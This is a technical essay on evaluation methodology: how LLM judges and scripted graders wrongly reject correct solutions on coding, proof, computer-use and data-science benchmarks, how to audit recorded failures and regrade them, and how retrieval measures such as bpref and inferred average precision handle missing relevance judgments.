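In SWE-Cycle, the coding benchmark, judges wrongly accepted fewer bad submissions when they had the reference patch, and still rejected almost no correct ones. This seems to be a stronger defence of using references, but the error rates assume that the scripted tests are correct, which *SWE-Cycle* gives good reason to doubt. It attributed 36% of 3,267 disagreements between the scripts and the judge to scripts that were too strict, often because they rejected code equivalent to the reference.

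The researchers' example shows how this distorts the error rates. An agent added a filter to the web framework Django with the same logic as the reference patch, but left unresolved merge conflicts in a test file. The script failed the submission. The judge with the reference gave it 4 out of 4, while the judge without it gave 1 out of 4 because of the conflicts. The researchers consider the submission correct and use it to argue that a reference keeps judges from rejecting valid work. But when the script is the standard, the 4 counts as a wrong acceptance and the 1 as the right verdict. The example also provides little evidence about unusual methods, because the agent used the same logic as the reference.

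On tasks where agents did all the work from setup to testing, judges without the reference scored code 18.4 points higher than judges with it. The researchers call this inflation, and much of it may be. But for marks based on reading the code, their scoring guide reserves the top mark for patches "highly aligned with gold direction", so judges with the reference were instructed to reward resemblance to it. Nearly all of the difference came from these marks. The marks based on running the code hardly changed, which suggests that a reference adds little when a judge can test the code.

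The researchers also grouped submissions by their score from the judge with the reference. The judge without it scored the near-perfect group slightly lower, which they take as evidence that the reference had not lowered the scores of valid alternatives. But a valid alternative that lost marks for differing from the reference would be in a lower group, where the judge without the reference gave higher scores, by as much as 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1.

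### When judges rely too much on the reference

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "solution fixation" for cases where a judge penalises valid solutions that differ from the reference. In one example, the judge's written reasoning goes line by line through an invented conversation between Katniss and President Snow, characters from *The Hunger Games*, and compares it with the original scene. The judge treats Katniss's questions as a serious flaw because she hardly speaks in the original. The scoring guide had asked for some comparison with the original, so the judge was partly following instructions.

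However, they measured the reverse error. They inserted plot events from a reference story into weaker stories and counted how often the score rose by at least half a point. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, this happened for 53% of the altered stories, compared with 8% of unaltered ones. The result shows that judges reward resemblance to the reference, which puts a novel solution at a disadvantage in a ranking. It doesn't show how often a judge would fail such a solution outright.

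Seeing a reference made all six judges more accurate at picking the better response in ordinary pairs, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. But it made all six less accurate, by 0.2 to 4.5 points, when the researchers had rewritten the worse response to resemble the reference.

The deliberately wrong solutions in the physics study were official answers with one change, such as a flipped sign or an extra factor of ten. With them, GPT-5.2's marking error rose to 0.381, almost three times its error with no solution. The marking prompt told judges to credit an alternative method "if it is clearly correct", but this instruction was not enough to make them check the physics for themselves. Still, a corrupted reference is a harsher test than an unusual method, because a student who reaches the official answer by another method still has a final answer that matches an uncorrupted reference.

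### When judges ignore the reference

Judges can also grade incorrectly by relying on memorized facts instead of the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers in four question-answering datasets with different ones. It told 13 judges to grade by the given reference, so an answer that matched the replacement should have passed.

Many judges rejected it anyway. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with a randomly chosen replacement, and by 22 points with a plausible wrong answer. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement agreed with what the judge had learned in training, so the judges evidently understood the task and the errors came from conflicts with that training. For a benchmark, the danger is a reference newer than the judge's training data, such as the current holder of a title. The effect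 was weaker for facts that change quickly, which is somewhat reassuring.

Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points for random replacements but reduced it for plausible ones. Using a better judge helped more, since GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

These results seem to contradict the physics study because the two studies score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Following a false reference counts as an error in the physics study, whereas Lee and colleagues count it as an error when a judge doesn't follow one. GPT-5 nearly always followed the replaced answers, and its successor GPT-5.2 often followed the corrupted physics solutions. A benchmark that uses a recent judge will therefore probably reproduce the mistakes in its references, while an older judge may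 add other mistakes.

### Grading proofs

A proof has no final answer to match, so a grader has to decide whether each step follows. Graders usually work from an official proof or a marking scheme that gives points for certain steps, and those steps can belong to one method. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². A scheme for a proof by induction might give a point for checking n = 1 and the rest for the step from n to n + 1. But a student can instead write the sum forwards and backwards and add the two. Each of the n pairs adds up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n² and the sum is n². This proof is complete, but it contains neither of the steps in the scheme. A more detailed scheme doesn't necessarily help. The physics study cites earlier work on a thermodynamics exam with 252 students, in which fine-grained rubrics made AI grading less accurate.

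Li and colleagues tested judges on flawed solutions to Olympiad problems, with the official solutions as references. For each problem, a language model identified the theorems and the type of argument in the official solution, then rewrote the flawed solution to use them, leaving the errors in place. The researchers counted the cases in which a judge had located the error before the rewriting but not afterwards. The share was 47% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 36% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 11% and 8% for solutions without rewriting. Copying only the official solution's style misled GPT-4o-mini in 55% of cases.

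Some of the rewritten errors may have been harder to find whether or not the judge had the official solution. More importantly, the experiment tests only whether the judge accepts wrong proofs. Testing whether it rejects valid proofs would require it to mark some that use a different method, such as the pairing proof above, with and without the induction scheme.

A grading scheme can be fairer to other methods if it lists what any proof has to establish and deducts points for gaps. Where the task allows formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean avoids this bias entirely, because it verifies every step and accepts any valid argument. The builder then has to fix only the formal statement in advance and make sure that it matches the intended problem.

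### Choosing and testing a judge

For short answers, the sensible default is to apply rules first and then a model judge. The judge should see the reference, because comparing two expressions is much easier than solving the problem. For longer work, a reference helps most when the judge can't reliably solve the task itself, or when only the reference shows how the question is meant to be read. It helps least when the judge can run the code or check the result directly.

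A reference also can't make up for disagreement among the human markers. In the physics study, five people marked the same short essays, and the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.05. Giving the models the marking guidance did not improve their agreement with the human ranking.

When a task has many possible solutions, a builder can have the judge assess the work twice, first without the reference and then with it. If the verdicts agree, the reference didn't affect the outcome. If the verdict changes from pass to fail, the judge may have found a real mistake or only a difference from the reference, so a person should review the case.

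The wording of the instruction can address the known causes of wrong rejection. It should state the rounding tolerance and the acceptable units, since leaving these to the judge led to rejections like that of the 9.361 yards. The phrase "if it is clearly correct" may also be too weak, because it lets a judge reject any method that it finds hard to follow. An instruction that asks for a specific error is stricter with the judge:

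- "The reference is one correct solution. Accept other methods and equivalent forms. Accept numerical answers within 2% of the reference. If you reject a solution, quote the first wrong step and explain why it is wrong."

This may lead the judge to accept more bad work, so the builder needs to test for both errors. Four kinds of solution are enough to separate the possible causes:

| | Correct solution | Flawed solution |
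|---|---|---|
| Same method as the reference | A rejection points to trouble with form, units or rounding | An acceptance suggests that resemblance hid the error |
| Different method | A rejection is the error that matters most for novel correct solutions | An acceptance suggests that the judge passes whatever it can't follow |

Problems with two known solutions are especially useful because the builder can show the judge one solution as the reference and submit the other, then swap them. If the judge accepts each solution when it matches the reference but rejects it when the other one is the reference, it must be rejecting solutions because their method differs from the reference's. People should confirm that both solutions are correct, because using the benchmark's own tests for this would repeat the weakness in SWE-Cycle's comparison.

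A small test set can expose a serious problem but can't rule out a moderate one. If a judge accepts all 60 correct solutions that use methods other than the reference's, it could still wrongly reject about 5% of such solutions in general. If the judge will also supply training rewards, the builder should add empty and garbled answers to the test set and keep comparing the judge's verdicts with an independent judge's during training.

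## Auditing recorded failures for correct work

A benchmark with loosened tests and a well-checked judge can still reject correct work in ways its builder did not foresee. Finding out how often this happens requires examining attempts that the benchmark recorded as failures. Such an audit checks whether each attempt was correct, so it comes closer to measuring f, the rate of wrong rejection, than OpenAI's reviews of the SWE-bench benchmarks, which checked whether each task was sound.

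### How to run an audit

1. Divide the recorded failures into groups, called strata, by system and type of task, and draw a random sample from each.
2. Keep the full record of every sampled attempt, including the task text, the agent's actions, what it saw on screen, its final result and the grader's log.
3. Label each attempt as a real failure, a wrong rejection, a broken task or unclear. A task is broken if no agent could have completed it, for example because a website was down.
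4. Have at least two reviewers label each attempt from the same written instructions, without seeing each other's labels.
5. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.
6. Report the share of wrong rejections with an interval.

The sample has to be random because auditors who pick the most suspicious failures will find many errors but won't learn how common they are. Stratifying the sample by system ensures that every system is represented, but the auditor then has to weight the results. If one system has 400 failures, another has 100 and the auditor takes 50 from each, the first system's rate should count four times as much in the overall figure.

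With the label "unclear", reviewers don't have to guess when the record is incomplete. Reviewers often disagree even when the record is complete. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people watched recordings of each of 931 attempts by phone-operating agents, and pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an attempt succeeded 88.4% of the time on average. They settled disagreements by discussion. Discussion can bring out a detail that one reviewer missed, but a confident reviewer can also sway the others, so the original labels are worth keeping.

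### An audit of 150 failed computer-use attempts

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure for agents that operate a browser or desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They took 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, and 93 came from a collection of web tasks that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had released with *AgentRewardBench*, a study of automatic graders.

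For the web tasks, they shuffled each agent's failures on each benchmark and took one from each agent in turn until they reached a quota. For OSWorld, they took 20 failures from each of three agents' runs, rotating through the applications. They used eight of the 158 attempts to try out the labelling instructions and left those eight out of the results.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 attempts independently. They gave the same label to 92.7% of them, but high agreement is easy to reach when most attempts are real failures. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

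κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The models' kappa was 0.71, which implies that they would have agreed on about 75% of the labels by chance.

Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' labels or each other's. They labelled all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed, mostly about why an agent had failed rather than whether it had, and a random sample of 30 on which the models agreed. When the two groups agreed, their label was final, and otherwise a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 attempts kept the models' shared label, which saved human work but left any mistake that both models made there uncorrected.

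The results were as follows. The intervals for the individual benchmarks come from applying the same formula to the counts.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures audited | Wrong rejections | 95% interval | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 10–42% | 0 | 0 |
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 7–25% | 2 | 0 |
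| VisualWebArena | As WebArena, plus images | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 5–32% | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0–14% | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a stored answer | 23 | 0 | 0–14% | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 6.7–16.6% | 7 | 5 |

These are Wilson intervals. For k wrong rejections among n failures, with r = k/n and z = 1.96, the limits are

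(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This interval still has width when k is 0, unlike the simplest textbook interval. Finding no wrong rejections in 24 failures is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 14%. An auditor would need 73 failures with no wrong rejections to lower the upper limit to 5%.

The checking methods help explain the differences. WebArena often compares the wording of an answer with a stored string. In one task, an agent correctly identified which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book, but the benchmark recorded a failure. Lù and colleagues found another case where a full sentence naming the right national park failed because the grader accepted only the name. On OSWorld, the wrongly rejected agents had reached the goal by a valid route that the checks on the computer's final state did not allow for.

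WorkArena checks particular fields in ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT and staff requests. Such tasks probably leave less room for a different correct result. If wrong rejections were equally common among failures on WorkArena and WebArena, all five would have fallen on WebArena only about 2% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But a grader that checks records can still reject correct work. On WorkArena++, a harder benchmark that uses the same software, experts recruited by Lù and colleagues judged 18.4% of GPT-4o's attempts successful, while the official grader passed 4.6%.

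On AssistantBench, the problem was instead access to the live web, which its questions require. Agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. Lù and colleagues had switched these runs to DuckDuckGo because the original search page blocked automated browsers, so some of this trouble came from the set-up of the runs rather than the questions. Agents that can't search rarely reach a correct answer, so finding no wrong rejections is only weak evidence in favour of AssistantBench's grader.

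The intervals account only for sampling error, but the results also varied by reviewer. On the same 104 attempts, Claude blamed the grader or the task for 8 recorded failures, GPT-5.5 and one human group for 14 each, and the other human group for 21. These attempts included every case on which the models disagreed, so reviewers would probably agree more often on an ordinary sample. Still, if the audit had used a single reviewer, its reported rate could have more than doubled depending on which reviewer it used.

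The number of wrong rejections that reviewers find also depends on the evidence they see. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots and left the agents' actions and written reasoning, GPT-5.5 detected 8 wrong rejections instead of 14, and Claude detected 6 instead of 10. A log may record that an agent clicked a button without showing whether the page then displayed what the user wanted. A benchmark that publishes only text logs will therefore tend to look fairer than it is.

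Reviewers could see from the labels that every attempt in the sample was a recorded failure, and this may have made them more inclined to find fault. Mixing in some recorded passes and hiding the benchmark's verdict would avoid this problem. It would also reveal wrong acceptances, which the audit could not measure.

### From a share of failures to a share of correct work

The 10.7% is the share of failures that were actually correct, so it must be converted to get f, the share of correct attempts that were marked wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts pass a benchmark and all 40 are correct. About 6.4 of the 60 failures are then also correct, for a total of 46.4 correct attempts, and f is 6.4/46.4, or about 14%. Given the audit's interval for the share of failures, f in this example could be between 9% and 20%.

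If s is the benchmark's pass rate, r is the share of failures that are correct, and all passes are valid, then

f = r(1 − s) / (s + r(1 − s))

The share of correct work that a benchmark rejects, f, depends on the pass rate as well as on r. When r is 10.7%, f is 49% at a pass rate of 10% but only 2.6% at a pass rate of 80%. If some passes are invalid, fewer attempts are correct and f is higher. With four invalid passes among the 40, for example, f would be about 15%. Correcting a score therefore requires auditing the passes as well as the failures.

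Lù and colleagues had experts label passes and failures alike, so their WebArena results make it possible to work out both shares:

| Agent | Success rate according to experts | Success rate according to WebArena's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

On average, the grader passed about 26% of attempts, and the experts agreed with 79% of those passes, or about 21 per 100 attempts. The experts judged 38 per 100 attempts correct, so the grader had rejected about 18 correct attempts per 100. These made up 24% of the attempts it failed and 46% of the correct ones. The 24% is close to the 21.7% that Dong and colleagues found for WebArena, but both studies used attempts from the same collection, so the match mainly suggests that different reviewers judged them similarly.

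The grader lowered Claude's score by 24 points but Qwen's by less than 4, and it ranked Qwen above GPT-4o although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. A single rate for the whole benchmark can't correct such a ranking, so an auditor who wants to compare systems needs enough failures from each of them.

Expert labels also contain errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) rechecked 30 randomly chosen attempts that the experts in this collection had labelled successful, and found that 8 were not. In one, the task was to open the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. If the same share of the labelled successes on WebArena were wrong, the grader's bias would still be large. Even if all of those errors fell on attempts that the grader had failed, which is the most favourable case for it, it would have rejected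 about 27% of correct work instead of 46%.

### How CORE-Bench went from 78% to 95%

When a system passes most of a benchmark, people can check every remaining failure instead of a sample. This happened with CORE-Bench, where a new scaffold and corrected grading raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the Princeton team that runs the leaderboard, separates the two effects.

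The scaffold came first. The 42% came from the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the model with the company's Claude Code scaffold and it scored 78% under the same automatic grading. The effect of the scaffold varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Best score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
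| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Carlini also found errors in the grading. The team checked them by hand, marked the model's answers to eight tasks as correct, and removed a ninth task, whose code depended on a dataset that was no longer online. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%.

Scores on the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, are multiples of 1/45, so the benchmark must have had 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 first passed 35 and failed 10. Its corrected score of 95.5% is 42 of 44, which leaves two failures. If all nine affected tasks had been failures, only one failure would remain, so one of the nine must already have counted as a pass. Seven or eight of the ten recorded failures were therefore correct work, which is 17% to 19% of all correct work. A very high share of recorded failures can thus be mistaken even when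 the benchmark passes most correct attempts.

Some of the errors came from a reasonable attempt to allow for rounding and random variation. The team had run each task three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one more run. The range is wider when the three results differ more. When a program gives exactly the same result each time, the width is zero, and the grader rejects an answer that differs even in a distant decimal place. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation, and Opus 4.5 often used a correct technique slightly different from the one the team had expected.

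These errors were much harder to notice when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents scored about 20%. A weak agent usually fails before the details of the grading matter, for instance because it can't install the software. An audit at that time would have found mostly real failures, and the team could have concluded that the grader was sound. A builder therefore has to repeat the audit when much stronger agents arrive.

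The correction also made scores harder to compare. The leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Some of the other systems' failures may have been correct too, so their automatic scores should be compared with its automatic score of 78%, not its manually checked 95%. The team points out that repeated changes to grading make it hard to compare results over time. A builder who keeps the old attempts can at least regrade them all under the new rules.

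### No passes, or several systems with the same wrong answer

Between audits, some patterns in the results can indicate which tasks to check. Anthropic suggests that a task strong models fail on every attempt may well be broken. More attempts make this evidence stronger, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of failing 100.

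*ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail in automatically graded environments, audited environments including nine that every agent tested had failed. All nine accepted their reference solutions, so the tasks were possible. Like SWE-bench's pyreverse task, though, they could still reject correct solutions that differ from the reference.

A fault in a task also may not have caused the failures recorded on it. *ProbeAgent*'s reviewers checked a random sample of 20 environments and found that six had a wrong expected value or an unclear output format, such as a check for exact spacing that the instructions did not mention. But of 940 classified failures, 95% were substantive and only 3.1% were artefacts of the testing software. Agents may often have guessed the expected format or failed for another reason first.

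If several systems agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, relied on such agreement while building ReviveBench, where agents repair old software or write programs such as circuit simulators and accounting systems from a specification. They found 28 faults in their graders, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

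In an accounting task, three models produced foreign-currency figures that were identical to the last bit but differed from the reference, which had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another task, three models wrote identical logs in which events occurred one step earlier than in the reference. The specification's worked example agreed with the models' logs. The builders had tested the grader by running the reference program through it, but the same program had produced the expected answers, so this test could not reveal the error.

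Agreement can mislead, however. In one case, four systems agreed on a number that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The task involved the area of a polygon whose sides crossed. The program that generated the data had repaired the polygon before measuring it, and the grading program had not, so the benchmark used two definitions of area.

The area of a bow-tie with corners at (0,0), (2,2), (2,0) and (0,2), taken in that order, depends on the definition used. The usual formula for the area of a polygon gives 0 because the two halves count with opposite signs and cancel. If a program first splits the shape into two triangles, their areas add up to 2. Several systems that apply the same formula will agree even if the benchmark's builder intended a different definition. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the generating and grading programs compute the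 same quantity before declaring a reference wrong.

Agreement among systems is stronger evidence that their answer is correct when many wrong answers are possible. Three systems that independently make a mistake will rarely produce the same eight-digit number, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Models also learn from similar data, so they can make the same mistake. Several systems can also fail the same task without agreeing. Three versions of GPT-5.6 all failed ReviveBench's circuit simulator task, but mostly on different circuits, which gives less reason to suspect the grader.

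A third check needs no agents. For numerical tasks, Liu and colleagues solved each case by the method the specification prescribed and measured the error. Four of their tolerances were too strict for the prescribed methods to meet, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

### Automated audits of benchmarks

Language models can also look for faults by reading a benchmark's files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and description of the computing environment. The model compares them and reports each suspected fault with the lines that support it. It can do this before any agent has attempted the task.

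The method is good at finding contradictions between files. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, had already been through several rounds of human review, but the tool found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers later confirmed. One task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for the structure of molecules, but the grading script searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that followed the instruction would fail.

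Those 12 faults don't show how much the tool misses, because the tool itself found them. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 faults. The best single model identified 13 exactly. Five models together identified 20, came close on three, and missed one entirely, an ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio". Deciding whether a model's report matches an expert's correction takes judgment, and when different models did the matching, the total was 17 or 19 instead of 20.

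Using five models also produces more to read. They made 383 reports on the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. Keeping only the faults that at least three models identified exactly would have left 11 of the 24 faults. Tu and colleagues went through the 272 reports that matched none of the experts' corrections and considered 24 of these reports strong, covering only five tasks. In one task, the reference solution left out two samples although the agent had not been told to do so. All five models noticed this, and the experts had not. The sorting took less than an hour and the five models cost under $15, so the false alarms are manageable, but a person still has to decide which reports are right. A model's stated confidence in a report is not a calibrated probability.

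The tool is weaker on the faults that matter most for novel correct solutions. Only one of the five models ever reported that a BIXBench judge was tied to a single way of solving a task. Showing the models an agent's program can help, since it gives them a concrete alternative to consider. On ScienceAgentBench, the best model found 11 of the 12 faults with this help, up from 10. On BIXBench, where the models saw only summaries of what agents had done, some improved and others got worse. Tu and colleagues leave benchmarks of web browsing, desktop use and repairs to existing software for future work, so their results don't cover SWE-bench or the five benchmarks in the computer-use audit.

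*Veritas* audits the graders for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. One model reported 723 suspected faults, and 158 remained after a second model tried to refute them. The researchers then checked 70 reports by running test solutions through the real graders, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' set-up.

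Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 concerned graders that were too lenient and 29 concerned graders that were too strict. In ReviveBench, Liu and colleagues found the opposite, and the difference may be largely due to how each group searched. Liu and colleagues often started from a system's rejected output, which makes wrong rejections easier to find. A model reading a grading script can more easily spot a missing check than come up with a valid solution that the script would reject. Neither count shows which error is more common among real attempts.

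To look for wrong rejections directly, *Veritas* also submitted correct work in altered form. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of agents that use software tools, has a model judge compare answers with a list of facts. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference on 47 of 500 tasks, although it also withheld full credit from the reference's exact wording on 25. On 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the grader accepted every altered solution. But a program had made these by adding harmless steps to the reference, such as an extra lookup, so they did not include different approaches such as upgrading the ticket first.

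## Retrieval measures that allow for missing judgments

An audit measures wrong rejections by having people recheck recorded failures. Retrieval researchers have also looked for ways to score a new system fairly with few or no new judgments. This is possible because a TREC judgment file shows which documents nobody has judged, so a measure can treat them differently from documents an assessor rejected.

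One small example is enough to compare the methods. A new system returns five documents for a topic:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment on file | relevant | unjudged | not relevant | unjudged | relevant |

Assessors judged four documents relevant to this topic and 20 not relevant. The system missed two of the relevant ones. If unjudged documents count as not relevant, precision at five is 2/5, or 0.40, and average precision is (1 + 2/5)/4, or 0.35. The true precision at five is 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, depending on how many of the two unjudged documents are relevant.

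### bpref

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure that uses only judged documents. They called it bpref, short for "binary preference", because it rewards a system for ranking relevant documents above documents that assessors rejected. Their original formula is

bpref = (1/R) × the sum over retrieved relevant documents of (1 − n/R)

where R is the number of known relevant documents and n is the number of rejected documents ranked above the relevant one, up to a maximum of R. In the example, the document at rank 1 has no rejected document above it and contributes 1. The document at rank 5 has one above it and contributes 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The two missed documents contribute nothing, so bpref is 1.75/4, or 0.44.

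Anyone comparing bpref scores has to check which version of the formula produced them. Buckley and Voorhees used a variant called bpref-10 in their experiments because the original compares very few pairs of documents when a topic has only one or two relevant documents. Bpref-10 divides n by R + 10 and raises the maximum to match. In the example, bpref-10 is 0.48.

The formula in later descriptions, such as the lecture slides *Advanced Topics in Information Retrieval* (2014) from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, divides n by the smaller of R and N, where N is the number of rejected documents. The change matters only when N is smaller than R. Suppose a topic has 20 relevant documents and five rejected ones, and a system ranks all five rejected documents first. The system scores 0.75 under the original formula and 0 under the later one.

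Differences can also come from software. According to NIST, versions 6 to 7.3 of its scoring program, trec_eval, contained a bug in bpref. A note in the program's files, *bpref bug*, describes a rerun of the 2004 experiments with and without the bug. The two versions' agreement with MAP, measured by Kendall's tau, differed by no more than 0.01 except when only 1% or 2% of the judgments remained. The bug therefore hardly affects the conclusions of those experiments, but individual scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

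Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref-10 by deleting judgments at random from three TREC collections and comparing each new ranking of the systems with the ranking from the full set. Tau stayed above 0.9 until about a quarter of the judgments remained on TREC-8, and until about half remained on the noisiest collection. The rankings by MAP changed more, and MAP scores fell steadily as judgments were removed. On the noisiest collection, though, precision at ten was slightly more stable than bpref-10 once 40% or less of the judgments remained.

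### Condensed lists

A simpler way to ignore unjudged documents is to delete them from the ranking and then apply an ordinary measure. Sakai, in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, calls the shortened ranking a condensed list. The example ranking becomes relevant, not relevant, relevant, so precision rises from 0.40 to 2/3, or 0.67. Average precision on the condensed list, written AP′, is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. The method works with any measure, including those that, unlike bpref, distinguish highly relevant from slightly relevant documents.

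Sakai also showed that the two approaches are closely related. In AP′, a relevant document at position k of the condensed list contributes 1 − n/k, where n is again the number of rejected documents above it. The original bpref divides the same n by R instead, so it hardly distinguishes the top of the ranking from the rest when a topic has many relevant documents. If R and N are both 500, moving the first relevant document from position 2 to position 1 raises its contribution to AP′ from 0.5 to 1, but its contribution to bpref only from 0.998 to 1. In Sakai's experiments, some condensed-list measures were also more robust than bpref to the loss of judgments.

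Unjudged documents don't affect either measure. Suppose the system in the example had put 50 more of them between its first and last results. Average precision would fall from 0.35 to 0.26, while bpref and AP′ would stay the same. That is an advantage if most of the 50 are relevant, but if all of them are irrelevant, the system has become much worse and neither score would show it.

### Inferred average precision

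Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, took a different approach, which was to estimate the average precision that a system would have if assessors judged the whole pool. Assessors judge only a random sample of the pool. The method relies on the fact that average precision equals the average outcome of the following procedure:

1. Pick one of the topic's relevant documents at random and note its rank, k. If the system did not retrieve it, record 0 and stop.
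2. Pick a rank at random from 1 to k.
3. Record 1 if the document at that rank is relevant, and 0 if it isn't.

Steps 2 and 3 give, on average, the precision at rank k, and step 1 averages this over the relevant documents. When only a sample has judgments, Yilmaz and Aslam estimate the precision at a relevant document as

1/k + (d/k) × rel/(rel + nonrel)

The term 1/k accounts for the relevant document itself. Of the documents ranked above it, d are in the pool, sampled or not, and assessors have judged rel of these relevant and nonrel not relevant. The formula assumes that the unsampled pool documents are relevant as often as the sampled ones, and it counts any document outside the pool as not relevant. This version omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

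Inferred average precision corrects for pooled documents that were not judged, but not for documents outside the pool. If the two unjudged documents in the example were in the pool but not in the sample, the estimated precision at rank 5 is 1/5 + (4/5)(1/2), or 0.60, and inferred average precision is (1 + 0.60)/4, or 0.40. If no pooled system found them, the estimate at rank 5 is 1/5 + (2/5)(1/2), or 0.40, and inferred average precision is 0.35, the same as when unjudged documents count as wrong.

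Yilmaz and Aslam compared their measure with bpref-10 on TREC-8, again after deleting judgments at random. Error in this table is the root-mean-square difference from MAP with full judgments, and tau compares the system rankings with MAP's:

| Judgments kept | Error, inferred AP | Error, bpref-10 | Tau, inferred AP | Tau, bpref-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.920 | 0.899 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
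| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.843 | 0.807 |

The errors make bpref look worse than it is, because bpref was not designed to estimate MAP. The differences in tau are a fairer comparison, and they are small.

The stronger case for sampling is that it gives more accurate estimates than a shallow pool from the same number of judgments. Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz (2005), in *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*, gave promising documents a higher chance of selection and weighted the judgments to compensate. With 494 judgments per topic on TREC-8, about 22% of the full pool, their MAP estimates had an error of 0.004. A pool of the top 20 results from every run needed as many judgments and had an error of 0.036. The shallow pool's errors also went mostly in one direction, so averaging over more topics would not have removed them.

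### Missing at random or missing for a reason

A judgment can be missing because of a random draw, or because no pooled system ranked the document highly enough. The difference decides whether it is safe to ignore unjudged documents. Let u be the share of a system's top results that are unjudged, a the share of its judged results that are relevant, and b the share of its unjudged results that are relevant. Then

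true precision = (1 − u)a + ub

Counting unjudged documents as wrong gives (1 − u)a, which is too low by ub. Using only the judged documents gives a, which is too high by u(a − b) if b is smaller than a. When judgments are missing at random, b equals a on average, so leaving out the unjudged documents introduces no bias. An experiment that deletes judgments at random therefore creates the condition under which these measures work.

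Buckley and Voorhees assumed that their reduced sets of judgments were incomplete but fair to every system. They said bpref is valid if, at any given rank of a system's results, a relevant document is as likely to have a judgment as an irrelevant one. They warned that a good system with a novel approach might break this condition by retrieving more irrelevant documents from outside the pool.

Buckley and Voorhees thought this was unlikely to matter in practice, because 54 of the 124 TREC-8 runs they studied had not contributed to the pool and bpref still agreed strongly with MAP on all of them. This is weak reassurance, because the 124 runs came from only 38 research groups, so many of the 54 probably resembled runs that had contributed. Also, MAP counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, so agreement with it doesn't show that either measure is fair to a novel system. Buckley and Voorhees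 called for more investigation.

For a new system, b is likely to be smaller than a. If a judged document appears near the top of the new system's results, at least one pooled system also ranked it highly. An unjudged document usually has only the new system's ranking in its favour. Deleting the unjudged documents therefore tends to remove the system's worse results and move its better ones up. Sakai writes in the lecture notes that standard measures tend to underestimate systems that did not contribute to the pool, while condensed lists tend to overestimate them.

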